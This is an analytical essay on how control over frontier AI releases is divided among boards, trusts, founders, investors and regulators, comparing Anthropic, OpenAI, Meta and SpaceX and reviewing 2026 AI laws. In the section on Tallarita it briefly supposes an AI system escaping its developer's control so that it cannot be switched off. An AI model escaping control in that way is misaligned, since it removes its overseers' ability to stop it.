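When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said the trust was experimental and it wanted to be able to correct mistakes in the design. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained the right to appoint more directors, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The announcement did not give the percentages.

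This failsafe addresses the complaint that nobody can remove a mission body's members. The crisis at OpenAI made that complaint urgent two months later. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking whether the same thing could happen to them, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Investors who feared a board beyond their control had an obvious reason to want a way to overrule the people who appointed it.

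Critics thought the failsafe undermined the trust. The trustees are most useful when they block something investors want, which is also when investors are most likely to unite against them. Some critics worried about Amazon and Google, which had put billions of dollars into Anthropic. Others imagined an activist investor who would buy enough stock to reach the threshold, strip the trust of its powers, install managers who cared only about profit and sell at a higher price. Without knowing the percentages, outsiders could not tell how realistic this was. A few large shareholders might be enough to reach a threshold of 60%, while a modest group of employees or founders could block an attempt to reach 90%.

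A supermajority of stockholders might also have had trouble stripping the trust of its powers once the trust had chosen most of the directors. Those directors could refuse to propose the necessary charter amendment, unless the failsafe gave stockholders another way to bring one.

Since the listing, a hostile investor can no longer get control by buying stock, because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares without ordinary votes and all Class A shareholders together have at most 49.9% of the vote on general matters. But there is apparently still a way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do it together. This fits with the creation of Class E stock, which has no economic value and gives employees votes on only a few matters. Libnanews also mentions separate conditions for amending the Class T share but doesn't state them. According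 to Stokel-Walker, any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

If Mowshowitz is right, the old criticism no longer fits Anthropic very well. The power to overrule the trust would have passed from outside investors to the company's founders and staff, whom the trust's directors supervise. They would not need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, because they would have a formal vote. They may use it more responsibly than investors would, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also own stock, and the founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the board is there to check.

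The main uncertainty is again how many votes an override needs. An override that needs only the Class F share and half of the employees' votes would leave the trust weak. If it also needs nine-tenths of the employees, or a majority of the public's shares, the trust would be fairly secure against everything except near-unanimous opposition.

### A disputed release at each company

Suppose each company has a new model that will earn several billion dollars a year and is due for release on Monday. The Thursday before, its safety engineers find that the model can help a beginner break into the control systems of water plants. They ask for a two-month delay. The chief executive thinks the risk is small and wants to go ahead.

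At OpenAI, the engineers' findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends a delay. Altman can reject the recommendation, but the SSC can then order OpenAI to hold the model back. It does not need the agreement of Altman, the company's board, the shareholders or a court, and the memorandum imposes no waiting period. If the findings reach Kolter on Friday, the committee could meet and stop the release the same day. It would not have to dismiss anyone, so it could avoid a confrontation like the one that brought down the old board.

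The company's board could also stop Altman, and on a question of safety it would have to ignore the lost revenue. If he defied the committee, the board could dismiss him. If the board took his side, the Foundation could replace its members. That would take longer, and it is unlikely unless some directors change their minds, because many of the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's arrangement therefore depends mostly on the committee. It fails if Kolter does not hear about the dispute before Monday, or if the committee accepts Altman's view.

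At Anthropic, it is less clear who makes the final decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for a dangerous release to go to the board. But Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's affairs, so a majority of the directors can forbid a release even if managers have not asked them. With all seven present, that takes four votes. Narasimhan and Liddell, the members of the safety and risk committee, could raise the matter on Friday and would need two more directors to agree. The four directors chosen by the trust could together delay a release even if the other three voted against it.

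If the board allowed the release, the trustees would have no direct way to stop it. They could remove the directors who voted for it, find replacements and wait for the new board to meet and reverse the decision. In theory they could do this over a weekend if they had candidates ready, but it would probably take weeks, and by then people would be using the model. The trustees' power works best long before a release, when they choose directors who will want to hear from the engineers and who know that the trustees could replace them.

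Founder LLC has no formal part in the decision either. Four of the founders could use its votes to elect different people to the three seats the trust does not fill, but this would not give them a board majority. Their influence over the release would come mainly from their jobs, since several of them run the research and computing the company depends on. They could also try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, but a board decision to delay the model would stand while they organised the vote.

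OpenAI has the more direct brake, since a committee outside the company's board can stop one release without changing anything else. But the people who operate that brake belong to a board that overlaps heavily with the one it supervises, and the Foundation's 26% stake gives it a financial interest in the release as well. Anthropic's trustees are further from the money, and also further from the decision. The following table compares the main powers at the two companies:

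| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Make the first decision on a release | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Management in practice; the prospectus does not clearly assign the decision |
| Halt a release directly | SSC or the company's board, within a day if informed | Majority of the board, within a day or so if informed |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
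| Choose directors | Foundation chooses all of them | Trust generally chooses four of seven; Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote on the other three |
| Replace directors who allow a dangerous release | Foundation, though many of its directors sit on both boards | Trust, for the four directors it chooses |
| Remove or weaken the mission body | Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, with notice to California | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
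| Powers of ordinary investors | No power to appoint directors | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| Powers of public officials under the structure | Notice of major changes, regular meetings and a court to settle disputes | No comparable agreement in the listing terms |

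## The case for founder or chief executive control

OpenAI and Anthropic each divide control among several bodies, but at Meta and at SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's AI business xAI, the founder holds most of the votes. Supporters of founder control argue that a company that turns down dangerous but profitable work loses money for years, and they doubt that a leader whom investors can dismiss will keep turning it down.

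### Why one person might be the safer choice

In the water plant example, a founder with most of the shareholder votes could cancel the release the same afternoon without persuading a committee. Other shareholders could not replace him or his board, even if the share price fell the next day. A hired chief executive might also want to cancel, but she would have to explain to directors and investors why she did so when a rival went ahead.

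Secure voting control also makes it easier to keep to a long-term plan. According to Fortune (2026), companies usually defend supervoting shares by arguing that they let founders focus on a longer-term vision. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, warns investors that the company may invest in long-term projects "even if alternative uses with more short-term upside are available".

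A founder with a majority can also resist the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. Because his shares decide the result, he cannot tell himself, as a small shareholder can, that the damage will happen whatever he does.

Supporters could also point to OpenAI in 2023, when the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. If a popular founder, rather than the board, delays a launch, employees who oppose the delay have no obvious leader. They can still resign, but the founder starts with the loyalty that OpenAI's directors lacked.

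Founders make similar claims for themselves. In its filing, Anthropic describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Musk wrote in early 2024 that he did not want to make Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. He called that share "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned", as *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) reports. In October 2025 he told investors he worried that Tesla might oust him after he had helped build "this enormous robot army", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*.

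Musk's 2024 position is more modest than the full case for founder control because it leaves shareholders able to overrule him, but SpaceX went public on terms that prevent them from doing so.

### How Zuckerberg and Musk hold their votes

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has 60% of the votes, because he holds most of its supervoting Class B shares. No shareholder proposal can pass without his support. As the journalists Wang and Binnie point out, boards of companies with supervoting shares typically keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. However, a founder can respond by voting the directors out.

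SpaceX's other directors and shareholders do not have even the formal power to remove Elon Musk without his consent. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 with two classes of voting stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. According to the prospectus, Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the listing. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he holds more than 90% of that class.

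Some of these votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. SpaceX issued him 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that he keeps only if he meets certain targets, including a Mars colony of a million people. He can already vote these shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company, but he would have a large majority without them.

The Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when sold, so the class will probably shrink. Even if only a thousand Class B shares remained, their owners would still choose most of the board of a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

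Other shareholders have few ways to object. To put a proposal to a vote, they must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price. They must also seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes, which would have to include Musk because all the other shareholders together have less than 18%. Shareholders also need a 3% stake to sue the directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where they would have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers, so a suit over a careless release that injured thousands of people might fail.

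### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. Fan and Nguyen trace this structure, and Anthropic's, to concerns about AI safety. xAI's stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its performance every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

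xAI had removed the public benefit language from its charter by 9 May 2024, according to *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*, a note by the research firm Sacra. Reporters learned of the change from state records the following year. MediaPost reported in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* that xAI had made the change while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI bought Musk's social media company X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026.

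Sacra considers the status one of the few formal checks on a company that put speed first. It may have been a weak check if Nevada's law requires as little of directors as Delaware's. The yearly outside assessment was probably the greater loss, because it would have given the public some independent information about a company that one man controlled. The company gave up its stated purpose in little more than a year, although supporters of founder control say it lets a company keep to its purpose.

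### Child safety at Meta

Shareholder activists tried for years to raise child safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back, according to The Straits Times. In 2023 a coalition of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew of the risks and hid them from the public.

Meta agreed to settle in August 2026, during the second week of the trial. It put the cost at about $18 billion, including $5.3 billion that depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and making similar payments (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*). *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) gave a slightly lower total. Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

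Under the deal, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also give an independent auditor wide access to its information and let the auditor talk to the states' attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

Zuckerberg could have introduced the time limits years earlier. Investors might have complained about lost advertising, but they could not have removed him. He had the freedom that supporters of founder control want, but Meta made these changes only when it was on trial. His voting control did not protect him from competitors. Meta's chief legal officer said the plan's success depended on other platforms following, and the two-hour limit falls to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. A founder who fears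 losing teenagers to TikTok has much the same reason to delay limits as a chief executive who fears shareholders.

His small stake also affects his incentives. If Meta pays the full $18 billion, Zuckerberg's 13% share of the cost is about $2.3 billion, and the other shareholders bear almost $16 billion for a policy they could not change. Likewise, if he gives up $1 billion of Meta's profit to protect children, he loses only about $130 million himself. A founder with many votes and little stock therefore bears only a small part of the cost of being unusually careful or unusually careless, and his voting rights do not determine which he will be.

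The settlement is evidence against the claim that a founder whose control is secure will act on a danger before someone forces him to. It does not prove that ordinary shareholders would have protected children better, since they also profit when teenagers spend more time on Instagram and might have rejected the activists' proposals even if each share had carried one vote.

Meta's shareholders did keep one remedy, the right to sue its directors. Pension funds with small holdings did so in Delaware, for ignoring a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. Meta had paid a $5 billion fine over the agreement in 2019. The two sides settled in July 2025 on the second day of the trial, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a Greek news report. At SpaceX, funds of that size could not sue in this way unless they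 joined with others to reach the 3% threshold.

### Has founder control ever paid for restraint?

The best-documented example is Anthropic, though the account is the company's own. Anthropic says in its filing that it chose not to develop "certain commercially attractive offerings, such as image and video generation models", so it could use its computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful for cybersecurity.

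Both decisions probably cost Anthropic revenue. But the passage on image and video models gives no figure for the lost sales, and it describes a choice about where to use scarce computing power, which a company might also make for commercial reasons. The limits on Mythos Preview support the argument better, because they held back an existing product that customers would have wanted.

However, Anthropic made both decisions before its November listing, when the founders' company had not yet received its 50.1% of the votes. The decisions show that the founders were sometimes willing to give up sales, but not that they needed voting control to do it. A stronger example would be a founder who stopped a profitable product, faced an investor revolt and won only because of his supervoting shares.

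### What happens as the company ages

Investors' organisations accept that founders can be good for a company, but object to giving them control with no time limit. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, concedes in a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), that companies led by founders "can and do create substantial value". But it believes that unequal voting rights entrench managers and reduce a company's value in the longer term. It wants supervoting rights to end seven years after a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX's terms set no time limit on these rights.

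The concern is plausible. A founder may understand the technology better than anyone when the company is young, but twenty years later the technology will have changed and he will still have the same votes. But the Council cites no study for its claim about value, and the claim is hard to test. Founders can usually demand supervoting shares only when investors are eager to buy, so these companies may begin with better prospects than others and then seem to decline when they become ordinary. SpaceX's share price cannot settle the question yet. It has ranged from about $105 to $226 since June, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Tumbles 9%* (2026), but many things besides voting rights can move a share price in five months.

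Even good evidence on returns would show only whether founder control is good for investors. If a founder gave up a tenth of his company's profits to avoid a disaster, the decision would look like poor performance in a study of share prices.

Levine, DiNapoli and Frost's *Letter to SpaceX*, from officials responsible for public pension money in New York and California, raises the further objection that their index funds will own SpaceX shares once the company joins the main stock indices. The funds will not be able to sell those shares easily, and their votes will not change anything.

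### A change of mind or a change of founder

Founder control makes safety depend on one person's judgement and honesty. OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss Sam Altman when they stopped trusting him, although he was soon reinstated. If SpaceX's directors concluded that Musk had misled them about a model's dangers, they could argue with him or resign but could not remove him.

An honest founder may also change his mind. In 2024 Musk said Tesla's shareholders should be able to overrule him, and they still can, since he has about 20% of the votes. But SpaceX and Tesla are now considering a merger, which committees of independent directors at both companies are studying, though they have not agreed on terms. If SpaceX bought Tesla, Barclays analysts estimate that Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes, according to IBTimes UK. Tesla's shareholders would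 then lose the power to overrule him.

The other gap is succession, because the case for founder control rests on what a particular person knows and believes, and his heirs can inherit only his votes. The SpaceX prospectus warns that finding someone to replace Musk could be "lengthy and uncertain". He can pass Class B shares to family members, trusts and certain other entities without losing the ten votes on each. Control of a major AI developer could go to an heir who has never worked on AI, and the public shareholders would have no say. If Musk sold most of his Class B shares instead, another holder of that class could gain the power to choose most of the board.

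### Seven founders instead of one

Supporters can reply that boards also make bad decisions. OpenAI's board acted too hastily in 2023, and the Ben & Jerry's directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. A founder who has spent ten years on a technology may well judge it better than five part-time directors. But a founder with most of the votes can act without anyone else's agreement, which no single director can do.

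Anthropic's Founder LLC is an attempt to keep the founders' knowledge without relying on any single founder. Founders lose their place if they leave the company, sell too many shares or give the others "cause" to remove them. Even if the founders are united, the trust prevents them from having the complete control that Musk has at SpaceX.

How much a group helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If each of seven people misjudges one danger in five, and their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong only about one time in thirty. If they always agree, the group will be wrong one time in five, as often as a single founder. Anthropic's seven founders fall somewhere between these two cases. They left OpenAI together over a shared view of AI safety, two of them are brother and sister, and all seven own stock in the company. The group has stayed united for five years,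 which may mean its members have rarely had reason to disagree, or that they find it hard to outvote a friend.

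## The case for an authority outside the company

Supporters of outside authority object that investors, founders, staff and trustees can divide the power over a release in many ways, but none of them represents the people a release could hurt. Even if Anthropic's seven founders reliably caught each other's mistakes, all seven would still own stock in the company. If its model helped someone attack a water plant, the people who drink that water would have had no vote on the release. A mission body comes closest to representing them, but the public has no way to tell its members how much danger it will accept in return for a useful product.

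Supporters of an outside authority think that how much risk a company may impose on strangers is a political decision, which belongs to people whom voters can remove. Friedman thought so too, but supporters can also want directors to put caution before profit, as they just don't think caution inside the company is enough.

### Tallarita's warning

*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita published about two weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI, drew five lessons from the crisis. According to Board Agenda's summary, a company that is serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors. Independent directors also need a reason to pursue that purpose, which outside scrutiny of their decisions might provide. Tallarita wanted boards with more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see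 the risks differently from the people building the technology. OpenAI's old board may have had too little of it because so many of its members were AI experts.

He did not expect such reforms to be enough. In a review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, Matteo Gatti explains that Microsoft could have hired Altman and his colleagues and so acquired OpenAI's knowledge without paying its shareholders or accepting its restrictions. Gatti adds that if founders wrote a contract that completely ruled out the pursuit of profit, investors would prefer companies with vaguer promises.

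Tallarita warns that corporate governance only works while a company can control its technology. No contract can cover every situation, so governance gives someone the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. If a carmaker discovers a defect, for example, its board can stop production. But if an AI system had escaped its developer's control, the board might have the right to switch it off but no way to do it. Tallarita therefore wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, and thinks good corporate governance can help in the meantime.

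A government might not be able to switch off such a system either. The warning is therefore a reason to act before a model becomes dangerous, and a reason to prefer government mainly because a law can bind every developer at once. It also concerns an extreme case. If customers start using a model to attack water plants, a company that runs it on its own computers can usually withdraw it, although too late to protect the first victims.

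Gatti adds a reason that applies to less extreme harm. Boards with wide discretion serve investors fairly well because executives' pay, their career prospects and the threat of a takeover all push managers to raise the share price. Managers have no comparable incentive to protect the public. A company could instead write detailed safety duties into its contracts, but the lawyers who draft them work for managers or investors, and nobody represents outsiders in the drafting.

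Gatti mentions that outside groups could appoint directors, who might have a veto over sensitive matters. Such directors would weaken the claim that no arrangement inside a company can represent the public. But someone would have to decide which groups could appoint them, and if voters or officials decided, the company would in effect have accepted an outside authority.

### Four tools and a Monday release

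Suppose again that a model due out on Monday can help a beginner break into water plants, and that the chief executive wants to overrule the engineers who have asked for a two-month delay.

A licensing law would forbid the release until a regulator approved it, even if officials needed another month to study the engineers' findings. If the regulator could only stop releases, the model would go out on Monday unless officials heard about the danger and acted first. Licensing is better protection against a company that keeps quiet about a danger, but it also delays every harmless product while officials examine it.

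An independent audit would affect the decision less directly. An auditor who visits once a year is unlikely to be in the building that Thursday. But she might have found the previous spring that engineers' warnings never reached the directors. If the company had then fixed this, its board would now know about the water plants. She could not help if the directors heard the warning and released the model anyway.

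Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require AI start-ups to create a board safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They base it on the audit committees of listed companies. The committee would draw up rules for managers, require regular safety audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money they need for their models, but think the danger is serious enough to justify it.

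Their committee would give the engineers someone to call on Thursday. But it would only recommend rules to the full board, and the proposal gives it no veto over releases. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates, which would give investors some influence over who supervises the companies they fund. Tallarita might object that three AI experts are too close to the developers, although a committee without experts could struggle to follow the engineers' evidence. Companies could also avoid the requirement by incorporating in another state, whose law would then govern their boards. SpaceX chose to incorporate in Texas, and xAI first incorporated in Nevada.

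Liability would leave the decision with the company but make it pay for harm to outsiders. Take again the release that would earn shareholders $1 billion and cost outsiders $3 billion on average. An insurer would charge at least $3 billion to cover the risk. If the law required full insurance, the company would expect to lose at least $2 billion, and would probably hold the model back without being ordered to. This fits Tallarita's suggestion that the best hope for private control of AI safety is to make safety profitable.

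Without compulsory insurance, the threat of liability is weaker, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Insurers would also struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened. They might refuse to cover it, which would work like a ban, or cap what they pay, which would leave the worst losses with the victims.

### What governments can do at the end of 2026

Most of the new laws rely on disclosure and audits. The following table shows who could use each measure to stop a release:

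| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who can stop a release under it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission, within the EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody |
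| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody outside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | US Secretary of Commerce, if it becomes law |

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, so unless somebody warned the Commission of a danger beforehand, it would probably act only after the release.

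Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois Senate Bill 315 as the first US law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors. It covers companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and implement a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for the framework enough power, according to DLA Piper (2026).

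Under the Illinois law, a company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to do what it promised. As Akerman points out, the law does not let the state decide which models are good or bad. Monday's release would break the law if the company's framework rules out releasing a model that helps amateurs attack water plants, but it might comply if the framework is vague. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a model that earns $3 billion a year brings in $3 million in about nine hours.

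The law may still affect a board more than the fine suggests. Once a safety promise has legal force, the directors' oversight duty covers it, and they can no longer treat it as just another business consideration. Illinois also requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously and to send officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The summaries give directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023, but they could easily arrive after a release.

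New York's RAISE Act and an earlier California law also require safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, as Cooley (2026) explains, but neither requires an independent audit. Two new California laws lay the groundwork for a market in audits but don't require them either. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert organisations that assess AI risks. Its text, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers do not have to undergo an audit before they release a model. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, the court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit does not decide the case. This gives developers some reason to hire an auditor voluntarily.

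The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee ensure that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

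The accord's committee resembles Fan and Nguyen's, except that the published terms do not require its members to be AI experts. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could probably take on the role. At SpaceX, the committee's members would owe their seats to Musk. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also lets each company choose its own auditor and does not specify how to test a model.

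After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But they will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

Congress may go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after a system had caused a catastrophic incident. Two other bills would make companies liable for hacking by AI agents.

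*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without its Republican author. Trump could veto the bill. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so the poll does not show how many wanted officials to be able to stop an AI release rather than the building of a data centre. But it shows that voters can put pressure on an outside authority, which they cannot do with Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors.

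### Attorneys general as guardians of a mission

State attorneys general already have some power over AI companies, independent of the new laws, because they enforce the purposes of charities. They can generally investigate a charity, sue directors who neglect its purpose or misuse its assets, and ask a court to remove them. They have the most influence when a charity needs their cooperation, as OpenAI did for its 2025 restructuring.

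Critics doubt that state attorneys general can supervise such a company from year to year. Tallarita thinks they are already overstretched, and the new laws add to their work. The attorney general of Illinois will receive incident reports and audits from the largest AI developers, and will be the only person who can enforce SB 315, since injured people cannot sue under it. Large developers have to pay fees to the state, which could help if the money goes to specialist staff.

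Charity law is also poorly suited to judging whether a model should be released. The legal test is whether directors are loyally pursuing the charity's purpose, so if OpenAI's directors honestly believe that a risky model will benefit humanity, an attorney general who disagrees may have no case against them. An investigation could take months, whereas OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman in five days. Attorneys general also have this power only over charities, which include the OpenAI Foundation but not Meta or SpaceX.

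Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California and Delaware. This gives the public some say, but an official who takes a close interest in OpenAI may have a successor who does not, and a company can wait for the next election in the hope of less scrutiny.

### What regulators don't know, and whom they listen to

The most common objection to outside authority is that officials know too little and act too slowly. The laws partly support this objection. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These deadlines start after something has gone wrong. Officials also may not see everything in the audits. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details, and DLA Piper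 reads the law as letting them send the state the edited version, while Cooley says only that they must provide the audit report.

More staff and earlier reporting would help, but officials would still depend on the company for much of their information. That dependence is a stronger argument against licensing than against audits or liability, because a licensing authority has to judge every model itself. Insurers and courts need the same expertise, but liability makes the company pay for a wrong estimate without requiring a regulator to delay every product.

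Regulators may also come to serve the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. SB 813 requires California to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts, in the groups that help write its standards. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but their employers have an interest in standards that are easy to meet. Auditors have a similar problem because the companies they examine pay them. SB 813 tries to limit this by forbidding the organisations it recognises to accept fees that depend on the result. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the federal administration met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules for advanced models, then kept the rules private, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rules protect them.

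A government can also have its own reasons to want a release. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" when he signed the accord. A president who sees AI as a race with China may be no more cautious than an investor.

Events at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 show that such interests can affect even a company's choice of chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned from that post during a scandal that raised questions about the company's chip sales to China, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to reinstate him. It reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia had also lost about $1 trillion in market value, so the directors may have been responding to investors as well. Still, like OpenAI's staff in 2023, the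 politicians helped to undo a board decision that they had no formal right to make. Nothing suggests that they did so to protect the public from a dangerous product.

A third weakness is that a regulator has authority only over its own market. It can set conditions for selling there wherever the developer is based. Illinois's law covers any developer of advanced models whose products people in the state can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and few large companies will give up American or European customers. But these rules cannot stop a foreign company from releasing a model elsewhere, and an attack on a water plant can come from any country. Gatti thinks an international approach would work best, and is unsure whether Europe's rules will encourage cooperation or resentment.

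### How a mission body and a regulator could help each other

These weaknesses are a reason to combine outside authority with insiders' knowledge, but not to return the decision to the insiders, who stand to gain from the release. A mission body with access to engineers could tell a regulator about the water plants on Thursday, and a regulator with an emergency power could enforce the delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already pass on such warnings through its foundation's regular contact with California's officials. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the committee could also take its evidence to the Secretary of Commerce, who might otherwise learn of the danger from the news.

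The regulator could help the mission body in return. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue their work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. A law forbidding every developer to release a particular kind of model would have applied at Microsoft too. Directors who cited such a law could also have explained themselves to investors more easily, because no American competitor could have taken the sales. The law would not have helped OpenAI's directors in their actual dispute, which was about trust.

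Managers may tell a committee less if they expect it to pass bad news to the government, and the regulator would then miss the same information. A law could reduce this danger by giving engineers a protected way to contact officials directly, as Illinois does with a hotline run by its attorney general. It could also require the committee to report every serious disagreement over a release, so that its members would not have to choose between their colleagues and the public each time.

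## Do share prices and shareholder votes register harm to outsiders?

The argument that markets already supervise dangerous companies works only if enough of the damage would reach shareholders. Regulators and safety committees depend heavily on what a company tells them. Investors also know less than the company's engineers, but they have money at stake, which gives them a reason to look for bad news themselves. If they expected a release to end in disaster, they could sell their shares, which would lower the price, or vote against the directors.

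### What a company can lose

Suppose a company expects to gain G by releasing a model that has a probability p of causing a disaster. Call the harm to outsiders H and the company's assets A. The expected harm to outsiders is p × H, so society should want the release only if G is larger than that. But the company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it compares G with p × min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

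Suppose releasing a model would gain the company $20 billion but carry a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm, and the company has $1 trillion to lose. The company's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so it expects a net gain of $10 billion and releases the model. Society's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the gain. The company would release the model even if the courts worked perfectly and made it hand over everything it has.

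With these figures, the company would accept any risk below 2%, while society should accept no more than 0.2%. Making the disaster ten times worse would not change the company's decision, because it would still lose only $1 trillion. The comparison omits what customers gain beyond the price they pay, which the company does not count either. If a medical model were worth an extra $90 billion to patients, society would be right to want it despite the danger.

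*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when people or companies cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on running it safely.

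The AI company has the same reason to spend too little. Suppose $8 billion of safety work would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The work would spare outsiders an expected $50 billion but save the company only $5 billion, so the company would not pay for it.

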